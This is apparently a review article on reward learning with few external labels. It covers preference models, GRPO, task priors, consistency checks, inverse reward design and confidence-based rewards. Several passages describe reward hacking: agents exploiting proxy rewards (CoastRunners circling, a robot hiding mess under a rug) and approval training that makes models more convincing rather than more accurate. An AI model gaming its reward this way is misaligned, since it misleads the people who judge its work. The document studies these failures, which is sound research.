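# Reward learning with fewer external labels: task priors and consistency checks

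## What labels do in reward learning and what can replace them

Reward learning trains an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. The system being trained, called the policy, produces outputs such as an essay, a solution to a mathematics problem or a movement of a robot arm. A separate process gives each output a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that this approach is needed because users often understand their objective only implicitly. For example, most people can recognise a helpful answer, but few could define one precisely enough for a computer.

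Reward learning usually relies on external labels. An external label is a judgement of an output that comes from a source outside the policy, which can be a person, a trained classifier or a reference answer. These labels cost money and are often wrong on hard tasks, so researchers have tried to build rewards from what they already know about the task and from whether the policy's answers are consistent with each other. How well either can replace a label depends on what the label was used for.

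### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them access to the true score. While the policy acted, a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. At the same time, a neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these picks, and its output served as the policy's reward.

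A comparison is often easier for a person to give than a score, but the policy needs a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. Suppose that every output has a hidden reward *r*. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% probability, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the chance of a win predicted from the gap between two players' ratings. Training fits the reward model by minimising the sum of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected) over all recorded comparisons. If the model gives the rejected output the higher reward, the loss is large, and the update raises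 the chosen output's reward relative to the rejected one's.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. It also implies that people almost never err when the difference is large, which is false. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. This early design already treated human labels as noisy evidence about the reward.

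### From a reward to an update

Many language-model methods use a group-relative update. For each prompt the policy samples a group of *G* complete outputs, or rollouts, and each rollout *i* receives a reward *R<sub>i</sub>*. Its advantage is its reward minus the group mean:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, if two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

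Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known algorithm of this kind, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the advantages in the example about 1.73 and −0.58. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, some later variants drop this division because the standard deviation is small on very easy or very hard prompts, and dividing by it can make the gradients unstable. The division also causes a problem with graded rewards, which *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates with two groups of three. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect a large gap in quality, and rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 a small one, but both groups end up with practically the same advantages.

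If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works through the case in which all the rollouts are correct, and the arithmetic is the same when all of them are wrong. The update also doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that GRPO takes a list of rewards from a checker and does not itself determine what is true. Any other procedure that produces numbers can replace the checker, and the algorithm will still run, even if those numbers are poor rewards.

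### Where external labels come from

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, contractors took only three to five seconds per comparison, and a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Commercial language models need far more human time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about 500,000 dollars. The vendor typically delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early ones. Labelling robot recordings is slow too. In a study for *ARM* (2026), annotators labelled 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when they had to mark where each subtask began and ended, and 250 when they only had to choose among three values.

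Paid raters have biases that can pass into the trained model. Lambert lists several: the opening of an answer sways raters too much, they favour length and certain kinds of formatting, and they reward agreement with the user's views. Careful collection can reduce some of this bias, but it helps much less when the raters cannot do the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right on 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the training examples, where guessing would give 50%. Training on human approval can then make matters worse. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, cite earlier work in which it made language models more convincing to people without making them more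 accurate.

A trained classifier can apply a limited amount of human judgement to millions of outputs, using only computation. The classifier may be a reward model of the kind described above or a judge, which is a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. But its score is a proxy, and optimising hard against a proxy tends to produce outputs that the classifier overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, but this requires more human labelling.

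Reference answers avoid this weakness where a task has a definite solution. A program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the known one. The result is called a verifiable reward. Scoring takes almost no work, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new task still needs a new answer. In expert domains those answers are expensive, and an open-ended task may have several good answers or none that a rule can match. Matching rules also reject some correct answers because they are written in an unexpected form.

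*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, separates two obstacles to human oversight. Frequent evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate, such as the summary of a whole book or a long piece of code. Faster annotation tools and cheaper judges reduce the expense. They do little about complexity, because a judge that learned its standards from people who cannot assess the work has no obvious source of better ones. Complexity is the main reason label-free rewards interest safety researchers and not only people trying to cut costs.

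### Task priors and consistency checks

A task prior is an assumption about what counts as success on a task, made before anyone has labelled an output. Some priors are hard to doubt. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can run the prompt with and without the constraint and count the poem that obeys it as the better one, without a rater. Other priors are less certain. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses the format and length of a mathematical solution as the reward instead of a reference answer.

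In robotics, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes three kinds of prior reward: a formula that a person designs from quantities such as the positions of an object and its target, a reward function that a language model writes from a task description, and a reward learned from demonstrations. The last is similar to ordinary labelling because someone has to perform the demonstrations.

A consistency check tests whether several outputs are compatible, without needing to know which is correct. Some checks compare repeated answers to the same question. For example, the majority-vote reward is 1 for every rollout whose final answer is the most common in its group. Others compare logically related judgements. Wen and colleagues use two such rules: two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be true, and A cannot be better than B if B is better than A.

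The result of a check often becomes a pseudo-label, a label that the training procedure generates and then treats as correct. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge model this way. It averages the judge's verdicts over several samples and over earlier rounds of training, derives a pseudo-label from the averages, and rewards each new verdict that matches the pseudo-label.

Feedback from another AI model belongs in neither category, because it is still an external label. If a stronger model grades the policy's answers, a machine has replaced the person as the labeller, and that machine had to get its standards from somewhere. The boundary is less clear when a policy grades itself. Yang and colleagues place "self-rewarding" language models, which judge their own answers, between human-grounded evaluation and rewards without it, because many such systems still start from supervised training or use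 judging formats that people wrote.

A reward can also come from running a program. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integration. Finding an antiderivative can be hard, but checking a proposed one takes only a numerical evaluation at a few sampled points. The paper, whose title abbreviates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, divides label-free rewards into two kinds. Intrinsic rewards come from the model's own confidence or agreement, while external rewards come from a computation or a body of text that does not depend on the model. The difference matters when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives the same invalid proof eight times out of eight, it passes an agreement check, but a proof checker rejects all eight.

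### The two jobs of a label

A label helps to pick out which concept the trainer wants, and it identifies which outputs satisfy that concept. Nobody needs to separate these two functions when there is a full set of correct labels, but a substitute for labels may serve only one of them.

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Sorting the statements by either label would be coherent, so coherence alone is not enough to identify the sorting the trainer wants. That requires instructions, a few labelled examples, or luck in which feature the model picks up most readily.

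Two experiments by Wen and colleagues happen to separate the two jobs of labels, which are specifying a concept and helping the model apply it. Both use internal coherence maximization, a method that searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model can easily infer from one another. In one experiment, the model had to choose the better of two poems, and the "right" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A word search could apply that concept, but the instruction didn't mention the sun, and the method did no better than random guessing. In the blog-post task, the instruction stated the concept, but human annotators struggled to apply it. The method reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for the annotators, and matched training on gold labels, which the evaluation treats as correct.

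These results suggest that task priors mostly do the first job and consistency checks mostly do the second. A designer who writes a task prior is stating something about what she wants, but a rule about format still cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one in the same format. A consistency check can do the second job only once the instructions or some other input have settled the first. The rule about the letter g is an exception, because it does both jobs completely for that one property of the poem.

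Yang and colleagues sort methods into five levels, from those that need a human judgement for every training example to those in which people supply only goals, constraints and oversight. On this scale, a method can be more or less "label-free".

### Origins

Learning from a model's own guesses began in classification. According to He and colleagues, the idea goes back to entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004, and pseudo-labelling, which Lee proposed in 2013. Entropy minimisation trains a classifier to be confident on unlabelled examples. Pseudo-labelling trains the classifier on its own most confident guess as though a person had supplied it. Both methods rely on the assumption that the boundary between two classes runs through regions with few examples. Where that holds, confident guesses are mostly right, and making the classifier more confident does little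 harm.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) treats the shortage of labels as a safety problem. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner cares how she would judge the result after a few hours of close inspection, but training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy those by hiding a mess under the rug. The paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The baseline is to learn only from the labelled episodes, which is slow. The challenge is to use the unlabelled ones as well and learn almost as fast as if every episode carried a reward. For a first experiment, the paper suggests simple control tasks with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. It also lists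 a looser kind of supervision, effectively a task prior, in which people supply rules or facts about the data as a whole, for instance that sentences contain at least one noun on average.

Christiano and colleagues' reward model needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) also tried to minimize human annotation of rewards, for agents that learn from logged data.

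Work on training without labels turned to language models in 2022, when Burns and colleagues searched the internal activations of pretrained models for a direction along which contradictory statements receive confident and opposite values. Unlike the earlier classifiers, a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as truth and mathematical correctness from text. Training without labels could therefore aim at elicitation, or getting a model to use knowledge it already has. By 2025, several groups were using agreement among a model's own answers as the reward in reinforcement learning.

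## Prior knowledge of the task as supervision

A task prior can stand in for labels because it narrows down the reward before anyone has judged an output. Bayes' rule describes how this prior belief combines with later evidence. Let *R* be a candidate reward function and *E* some evidence about it, such as a set of recorded comparisons. Then

$$P(R \mid E) \propto P(E \mid R)\, P(R)$$

*P*(*R*) is the prior, the belief in *R* before the evidence arrives. *P*(*E* | *R*) is the likelihood, the probability of this evidence if *R* were the true reward. The new beliefs come from multiplying the two for every candidate and scaling the results to sum to 1.

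Suppose a designer is choosing between two rewards for a cleaning robot, one for speed and one for care. The owner wants care, but the designer gives speed a prior of 0.9 and care 0.1. The owner then compares pairs of clips, and each of her answers is four times as probable under the care reward as under the speed reward. After one comparison, the odds in favour of speed fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69. The probability falls to 0.36 after two comparisons and 0.12 after three. With a prior of 0.999 for speed, it would take five comparisons to fall below one half. A prior of exactly 1 for speed means a prior of 0 for care, and no evidence can correct that, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

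Comparisons also leave the belief unchanged when both rewards predict the same answer. If the faster robot is also the more careful one in every pair of clips the owner sees, the belief in speed stays at 0.9 even after a thousand comparisons.

In practice a prior of zero usually comes from an omission. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the common approach in which a robot's reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer lists in advance. For a robot that attaches a chair leg, these might be its distance from the chair, the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair. Bayes' rule then gives the weights θ:

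$$P(\theta \mid D, C, Q) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\, P(C \mid \theta)\, P(Q \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

*D*, *C* and *Q* are the person's demonstrations, physical corrections and rankings, which the formula treats as independent once θ is fixed. If the designer forgot to list the angle of the leg, every reward that depends on the angle has a prior of zero. If a person then keeps pushing the leg upright, no setting of the weights can express that feedback, and the robot can only attribute the pushes to some feature on the list. Mehta and Losey replace the list with a neural network, which can represent many more rewards. Their method still has a weaker prior, which is that what the person did is better than slightly altered versions of the same motion.

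Few of the methods below compute these probabilities. Most add a penalty to the training loss, which comes to much the same thing. Taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log P(R \mid E) = -\log P(E \mid R) - \log P(R) + \text{constant}$$

When the evidence is a set of comparisons, the first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second term is the penalty, which is large for rewards the designer considers unlikely. A language model's confidence in its own answers can serve as a similar prior, although nobody specifies it explicitly.

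### Constraints on the outputs

A penalty can sometimes do the whole job without any labels. Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, filmed a pillow in flight and trained a network to report its height in each frame. They had 65 trajectories and 602 images, and gave the network no heights. What they knew was that a falling object follows a parabola whose curvature depends only on gravity. For each run of five frames, the procedure took the network's five height predictions, found the closest parabola with that curvature, and used the remaining gap as the loss:

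$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left| \hat{y}_i - f(x_i) \right|$$

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the network's prediction for frame *i*, and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the height on the fitted parabola. The network receives one frame at a time, so it can't produce a parabola by counting frames. It has to locate something in each image that follows a parabola across the frames. On new images, its predictions had a 90.1% correlation with heights that Stewart and Ermon had marked by hand. A network trained on the marked heights reached 94.5%, and random outputs would have scored about 12%.

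The same idea failed at first on a man walking across the frame. The network was trained on the assumption that he moves at a constant speed, which it could satisfy perfectly by reporting the same position for every frame. Stewart and Ermon found that without a safeguard it always learned to do this. The problem hadn't arisen with the pillow, because a constant height doesn't have the curvature that gravity produces. For the walking man, they added a bonus for outputs that vary and a penalty for outputs outside the range from 0 to 10. The correlation was then 95.4%, compared with 80.5% for a network trained on labels.

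That comparison makes the constraint look more effective than it is. The dataset had only 11 trajectories, and the network trained on labels had memorised the training half. Stewart and Ermon expected a network trained well on labels to be nearly perfect. They also rescaled the label-free network's predictions separately for each trajectory before measuring the correlation.

Constraints can be logical as well as physical. In a third experiment, images showed up to four video-game characters, and Mario was present whenever Peach was. Two networks had to detect the two characters knowing only this rule. Answering "yes" to both questions on every image obeys the rule, so the loss needed three more terms, two of which favoured varied answers while the third required the same answer when the image was flipped. Even then a wrong pair of detectors could satisfy everything. Stewart and Ermon ruled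 it out by making each network decide from a single small region of the image. The result was correct on all 128 test images, but removing any of the three extra terms made learning fail. (Rules that relate a language model's answers to each other raise similar problems.)

Designing such a loss takes time, but the work doesn't grow with the amount of data. *Physics-informed Convolutional Neural Networks for Temperature Field Prediction of Heat Source Layout* (2021) reports that a network trained only on the physics of heat was about as accurate, on several error measures, as one trained on 4,000 labelled examples. With 8,000 labels, the supervised network was slightly better.

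A constraint can mislead training when the data violate it. If the walking man stops to tie his shoe, his true positions plotted against time no longer lie on a straight line, so the loss penalises correct predictions. Training then pushes the network towards predicting that he kept moving at a steady speed.

### Assumptions about the shape of a reward

Other priors constrain the reward function rather than the outputs. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) presents PRIOR, a method that adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss so that it can learn the reward from fewer comparisons.

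The first penalty uses a model trained to predict the last state of a recorded run from the earlier ones. The model's attention weights show which earlier states it relied on, and the penalty pushes the reward to concentrate on those states. This assumes that states which help predict the future also matter to the person giving feedback. The second penalty uses a classifier that predicts which of two compared runs the person preferred, and it pushes the reward for each state to match that state's influence on the prediction. This helps when the person preferred a run only because the other contained a disaster, since the ordinary states in the preferred run should then get little credit.

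Verma and Metcalf tested PRIOR on an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent had to reach the opposite corner. An error-free simulated teacher preferred runs that stayed closer to the goal on average. PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to recover a usable reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 96. Both methods failed when the runs were only three or five steps long. A toy grid with a perfect teacher is weak evidence about human feedback, although Verma and Metcalf report similar gains on a variant of one level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

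A much cruder prior, restricting all rewards to the range from −1 to 0, also worked. With 40 comparisons, PEBBLE had learned a reward that was higher near the goal but positive everywhere, so an agent could collect reward by wandering about and had less incentive to finish. When Verma and Metcalf imposed the restriction, both methods produced an optimal policy. PRIOR's reward was still closer in shape to the true one, with a distance of 0.54 against PEBBLE's 0.82, but on this task giving the rewards the right sign was enough to produce the right behaviour.

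The same restriction would do harm in a task where the agent is supposed to keep going, such as balancing a pole. If every step has a negative reward and dropping the pole ends the episode, the agent maximizes its total reward by dropping the pole at once. PRIOR's attention penalty can also mislead, though less obviously. A corridor the agent has to cross on every run may help to predict where it ends up, although the person has no preference about the corridor. The penalty then shifts reward towards the corridor, and the comparisons have to correct this.

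### Closeness to the goal, learned from video

Many tasks have an obvious test of success but no obvious measure of progress. A robot that is rewarded only when a drawer is open may try for a long time before it gets any reward. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) derives a measure of progress from videos of people, assuming that people handle objects fairly efficiently. If they do, the time between two frames of a video roughly indicates how far apart the two situations are.

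HOLD trains on about 220,000 short clips of people moving everyday objects. One version predicts the number of time steps between two frames. The other, HOLD-C, maps images to points so that frames close in time lie close together, and uses the distance between the points. Neither version needs labels describing what a clip shows, although one of the networks had used such labels in earlier training. The robot receives a picture of the goal, and its reward at each step is the negative of the predicted distance to that picture.

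HOLD worked best alongside the ordinary success reward. Training on the success reward alone needed 10 times as many samples to match HOLD-C on a simulated pushing task, and more than 18 times as many on drawer opening. The drawer task also needed an extra picture of the halfway point, with the gripper at the handle.

This prior was wrong for the pushing task. Without the success reward, the policy learned to move the arm to its position in the goal picture and ignored the puck it was supposed to push. An arm's position is a very good clue to how much time has passed in a video, so the learned distance depended mostly on the arm. The predicted distance alone was enough to train a policy to close a drawer. Alakuijala and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out human videos did not predict which version of the distance measure would train robots best, so a designer can't use that accuracy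 to choose one.

### Zero as the default reward

When labels are scarce, a simple option is to assume that none of the unlabelled data deserves a reward. This assumption is false whenever the data contains successes, but it can still help.

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* tested the assumption on four simulated robot-arm tasks, each with about 8,000 recorded episodes. The reward model received correct labels for every time step of 16 to 47 successful episodes, depending on the task. A model trained on these episodes alone gave erratic results, and the policies trained with it sometimes did worse than imitating the demonstrations. Adding the unlabelled episodes, with a reward of zero throughout, brought the policies close to those trained on the true reward. Without the unlabelled episodes, even eight times as many labels rarely helped as much.

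The incorrect zero labels do less damage than one might expect, probably because the reward model has to generalise. A successful frame in an unlabelled episode looks like the successful frames that are labelled correctly, so the model can give it a fairly high score despite its zero label. The errors remain if the policy is trained directly on the labels, without a learned reward model. Another method in the paper did this, assigning 1 to every step of a demonstration and 0 to everything else, and it did worse than imitation on two of the four tasks.

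The policy's training algorithm also mattered. The successful runs used critic-regularised regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem valuable. Another algorithm, D4PG, failed completely when trained on the learned reward, although it had reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that critic-regularised regression uses the reward only to weight actions it would imitate anyway, so a bad reward does less damage.

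### Written rewards and tidy rooms as evidence

Designers often write a reward by hand, and an agent that maximizes it literally can go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent scored highly by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

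Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes she chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. In Bayesian terms, a candidate true reward gives the written reward a higher likelihood if an agent following the written reward in those environments would score well under the candidate.

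Suppose the designer wrote a reward for crossing grass and dirt and never thought about lava. Lava didn't occur in her environments, so candidate rewards that penalize it and candidates that favor it explain her choice equally well, and the agent remains uncertain. If the agent also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava, but it may also go around everything else she never thought about, including a harmless puddle. And if her reward performs badly even in the environments she had in mind, the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the likelihood assigns low probability to such mistakes.

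In 2019, Shah and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the state of a room. People have usually been acting in a room for some time before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of the shortest route, they have probably been walking around it, which suggests that someone cares about it. The likelihood of a given reward is the probability that people pursuing it would have left the room as the robot finds it. The robot can therefore learn from the room's state before anyone gives it feedback.

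The inference depends on what the robot assumes about those people. A pile of unwashed plates might mean that the owner likes it there, or that she has been too busy to wash them. If the robot's model of her doesn't account for her being busy, the robot will treat the plates as evidence that she wants them there and leave them alone.

### Rewards that a model writes

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from drawers and vases, so it can supply a prior that a designer would otherwise have to write. Usually, the designer gives the model a description of the task and the names of the quantities that the simulator tracks, and the model writes a program that computes a reward from them. In Eureka, a system from 2023, GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated tasks, and they beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. GPT-4 still relied on human input,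 because Eureka trained a policy on each candidate program, scored the policy with a success measure that people had supplied, and gave the results to GPT-4 for another attempt. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can provide a reward without a program by scoring camera images on how well they match a sentence describing the goal.

These rewards can fail in the same way as a human designer's. If a program rewards the robot for bringing its gripper close to the handle but doesn't check whether the drawer moves, the robot can learn to hover at the handle. *Residual Reward Models* starts with the prior reward and adds a second reward learned from comparisons. The learned reward can cancel a mistake in the prior, provided the comparisons include cases where the mistake matters.

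### Why behaviour and simplicity leave the reward open

Each of these priors required someone to assume something specific. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a very general prior, one that favors the simplest explanation, isn't enough for a system to learn what people want by watching what they do, even with unlimited observation.

They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns wants into actions, including all its biases. Her behaviour is π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π in every possible situation and tries to infer *R* from it.

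Any reward *R* fits the person's behaviour π, because for every *R* there is a planner that turns it into π, for example one that ignores *R* and always outputs π. More data can't help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree with the natural objection that behaviour isn't the only evidence. They imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances from her cards, or she may want Bob to win and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. The same action is therefore consistent with opposite rewards. An observer could find out which reward she has by examining the procedure in her head, but only if they knew what each part of it represented, which is hard to work out for a brain.

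**Some absurd explanations are very simple.** Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Every pair that fits can generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Several bad pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines of code turn π into each of them:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
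|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |

Program length depends on the programming language, and the correct pair could be the shortest in a language built for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Another reply is to count running time as well as length. They show that the first pair still counts as simple by this measure, since it runs about as fast as π, and that the other two do if planners can read a reward's source code. Banning the three pairs is easy but still allows close variants, such as a pair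 that uses one trick in half of all situations and another in the rest.

**The opposite reward is about as simple as the right one.** If the correct reward and planner are both reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite direction, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour is unchanged.

Critics reply that the same trick works on any scientific theory. A physicist can insert two minus signs that cancel, and nobody thinks this undermines the preference for simple theories, because the version without them is slightly shorter. This reply is fair for an ideal search that can detect a difference of a few symbols. But two theories that make the same predictions are usually equally useful, whereas a system that maximises the reversed reward does the opposite of what the person wants.

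**The correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.** This is the weakest premise, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a sensible account of a person has to specify how large each of her biases is in each situation. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for inferring what people want from how they behave.

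Critics accept that the correct pair is complex but question whether it is more complex than the shortest program for π, since human behaviour is complex too. If that program works by representing wants and planning how to satisfy them, the correct pair is slightly simpler than the absurd pairs, which need a few extra lines. Armstrong has answered that the correct pair also fixes the size of every bias, and that no known simple operation extracts those sizes from π. Some sceptics go further and doubt that brains try to maximise a single reward. If brains don't, there is little reason to expect the shortest program to divide neatly into wants and planning.

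The conjecture is therefore open, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the correct pair is the simplest, it is simpler by only a few lines of code, and no realistic learning system can measure simplicity that finely. Something other than simplicity has to determine the choice between a reward and its opposite.

### Assumptions about human rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want or how well they pursue it. Such assumptions can't come from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

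Reward learning from comparisons has had one all along. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people tend to pick the output with the higher reward. Suppose instead that they tended to pick the lower one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(A) - r(B)}}$$

Fitting this formula to the same comparisons gives the same reward with its sign reversed. It fits exactly as well, so developers can't distinguish the two versions by collecting more comparisons. They use the first version because they believe people mostly choose what they want, and that belief is a task prior.

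The assumption that people make only random mistakes is a good prior when it is roughly true, because random mistakes average out, but a bad one when the mistakes are systematic. If someone repeatedly plans to go to bed early and stays up late, a model based on this assumption will infer that she likes staying up, and an assistant trained on that inference will help her stay up. Researchers have tried to correct for this by modelling particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. A more flexible approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the data.

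Treating people as irrational is also dangerous, because a system that believes someone is bad at getting what she wants can score higher on her inferred reward by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this follows from maximising that reward, unless the reward gives some value to her making her own choices.

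## Confidence and agreement as rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. This process provides two signals that don't require an outside judge. Confidence is how concentrated the probabilities were while the model wrote an answer. Agreement is how often the model reaches the same answer when run repeatedly on the same prompt.

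A developer who uses confidence or agreement as a reward has to assume that the model is less confident, or that its answers to the same question vary more, when it is wrong. The quality of the reward depends entirely on how well that assumption holds.

### Four measures of confidence

Let *x* be the prompt, *y* a rollout of |*y*| tokens, and *p<sub>t</sub>* the model's probabilities for token *t*, given the prompt and the tokens before it. He et al. list the main formulas researchers have used as rewards.

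Self-certainty measures how far each *p<sub>t</sub>* is from the uniform distribution *U*, in which all |*V*| tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(j)\big)$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

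Token-level entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Low entropy means high confidence, so the reward is the average entropy with a minus sign:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j \in V} p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

Sequence probability is the chance of the model writing exactly this rollout:

$$r = \prod_{t} p_t(y_t)$$

The probability gap is the difference between the two most likely tokens. One method averages it over the tokens of the final answer *a* only, so hesitation during the reasoning costs nothing:

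$$r = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t \in a}\big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$$

A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how the measures differ over a single step:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy | Top token's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
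| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.499 | 0 |

The last row is a toss-up between two tokens. Three of the measures rank it well below the row above, but self-certainty ranks it first. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, and here two of the four are almost impossible. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the model gives to tokens it would hardly ever use. He and colleagues describe minimising entropy as functionally similar to maximising the divergence from *U*. That is true of the first three rows, but the two measures disagree when the choice between two tokens is close.

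Using sequence probability as a reward favours short answers, however good the reasoning in longer ones, because each additional token lowers the probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a rollout of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of less than one in a billion. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes this bias, but a policy can raise any average by adding stretches of very predictable text.

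### Training on self-certainty

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. The policy generates seven solutions to each mathematics problem, and a small penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of a dataset called MATH. They compared Intuitor with the same algorithm using gold labels and using the model's most frequent answer as the label. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and the other two benchmarks test programming, which none of the runs in this comparison trained on. The figures are percentages correct:

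| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, Intuitor scored two to three points below gold labels, although the paper's abstract describes it as matching them. The vote came closer. The gains in programming are more surprising. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward encourages the policy to explain its reasoning before it writes code, because a spelled-out argument makes the next step easier to predict. They saw such explanations appear during training, but checked only ten programming questions.

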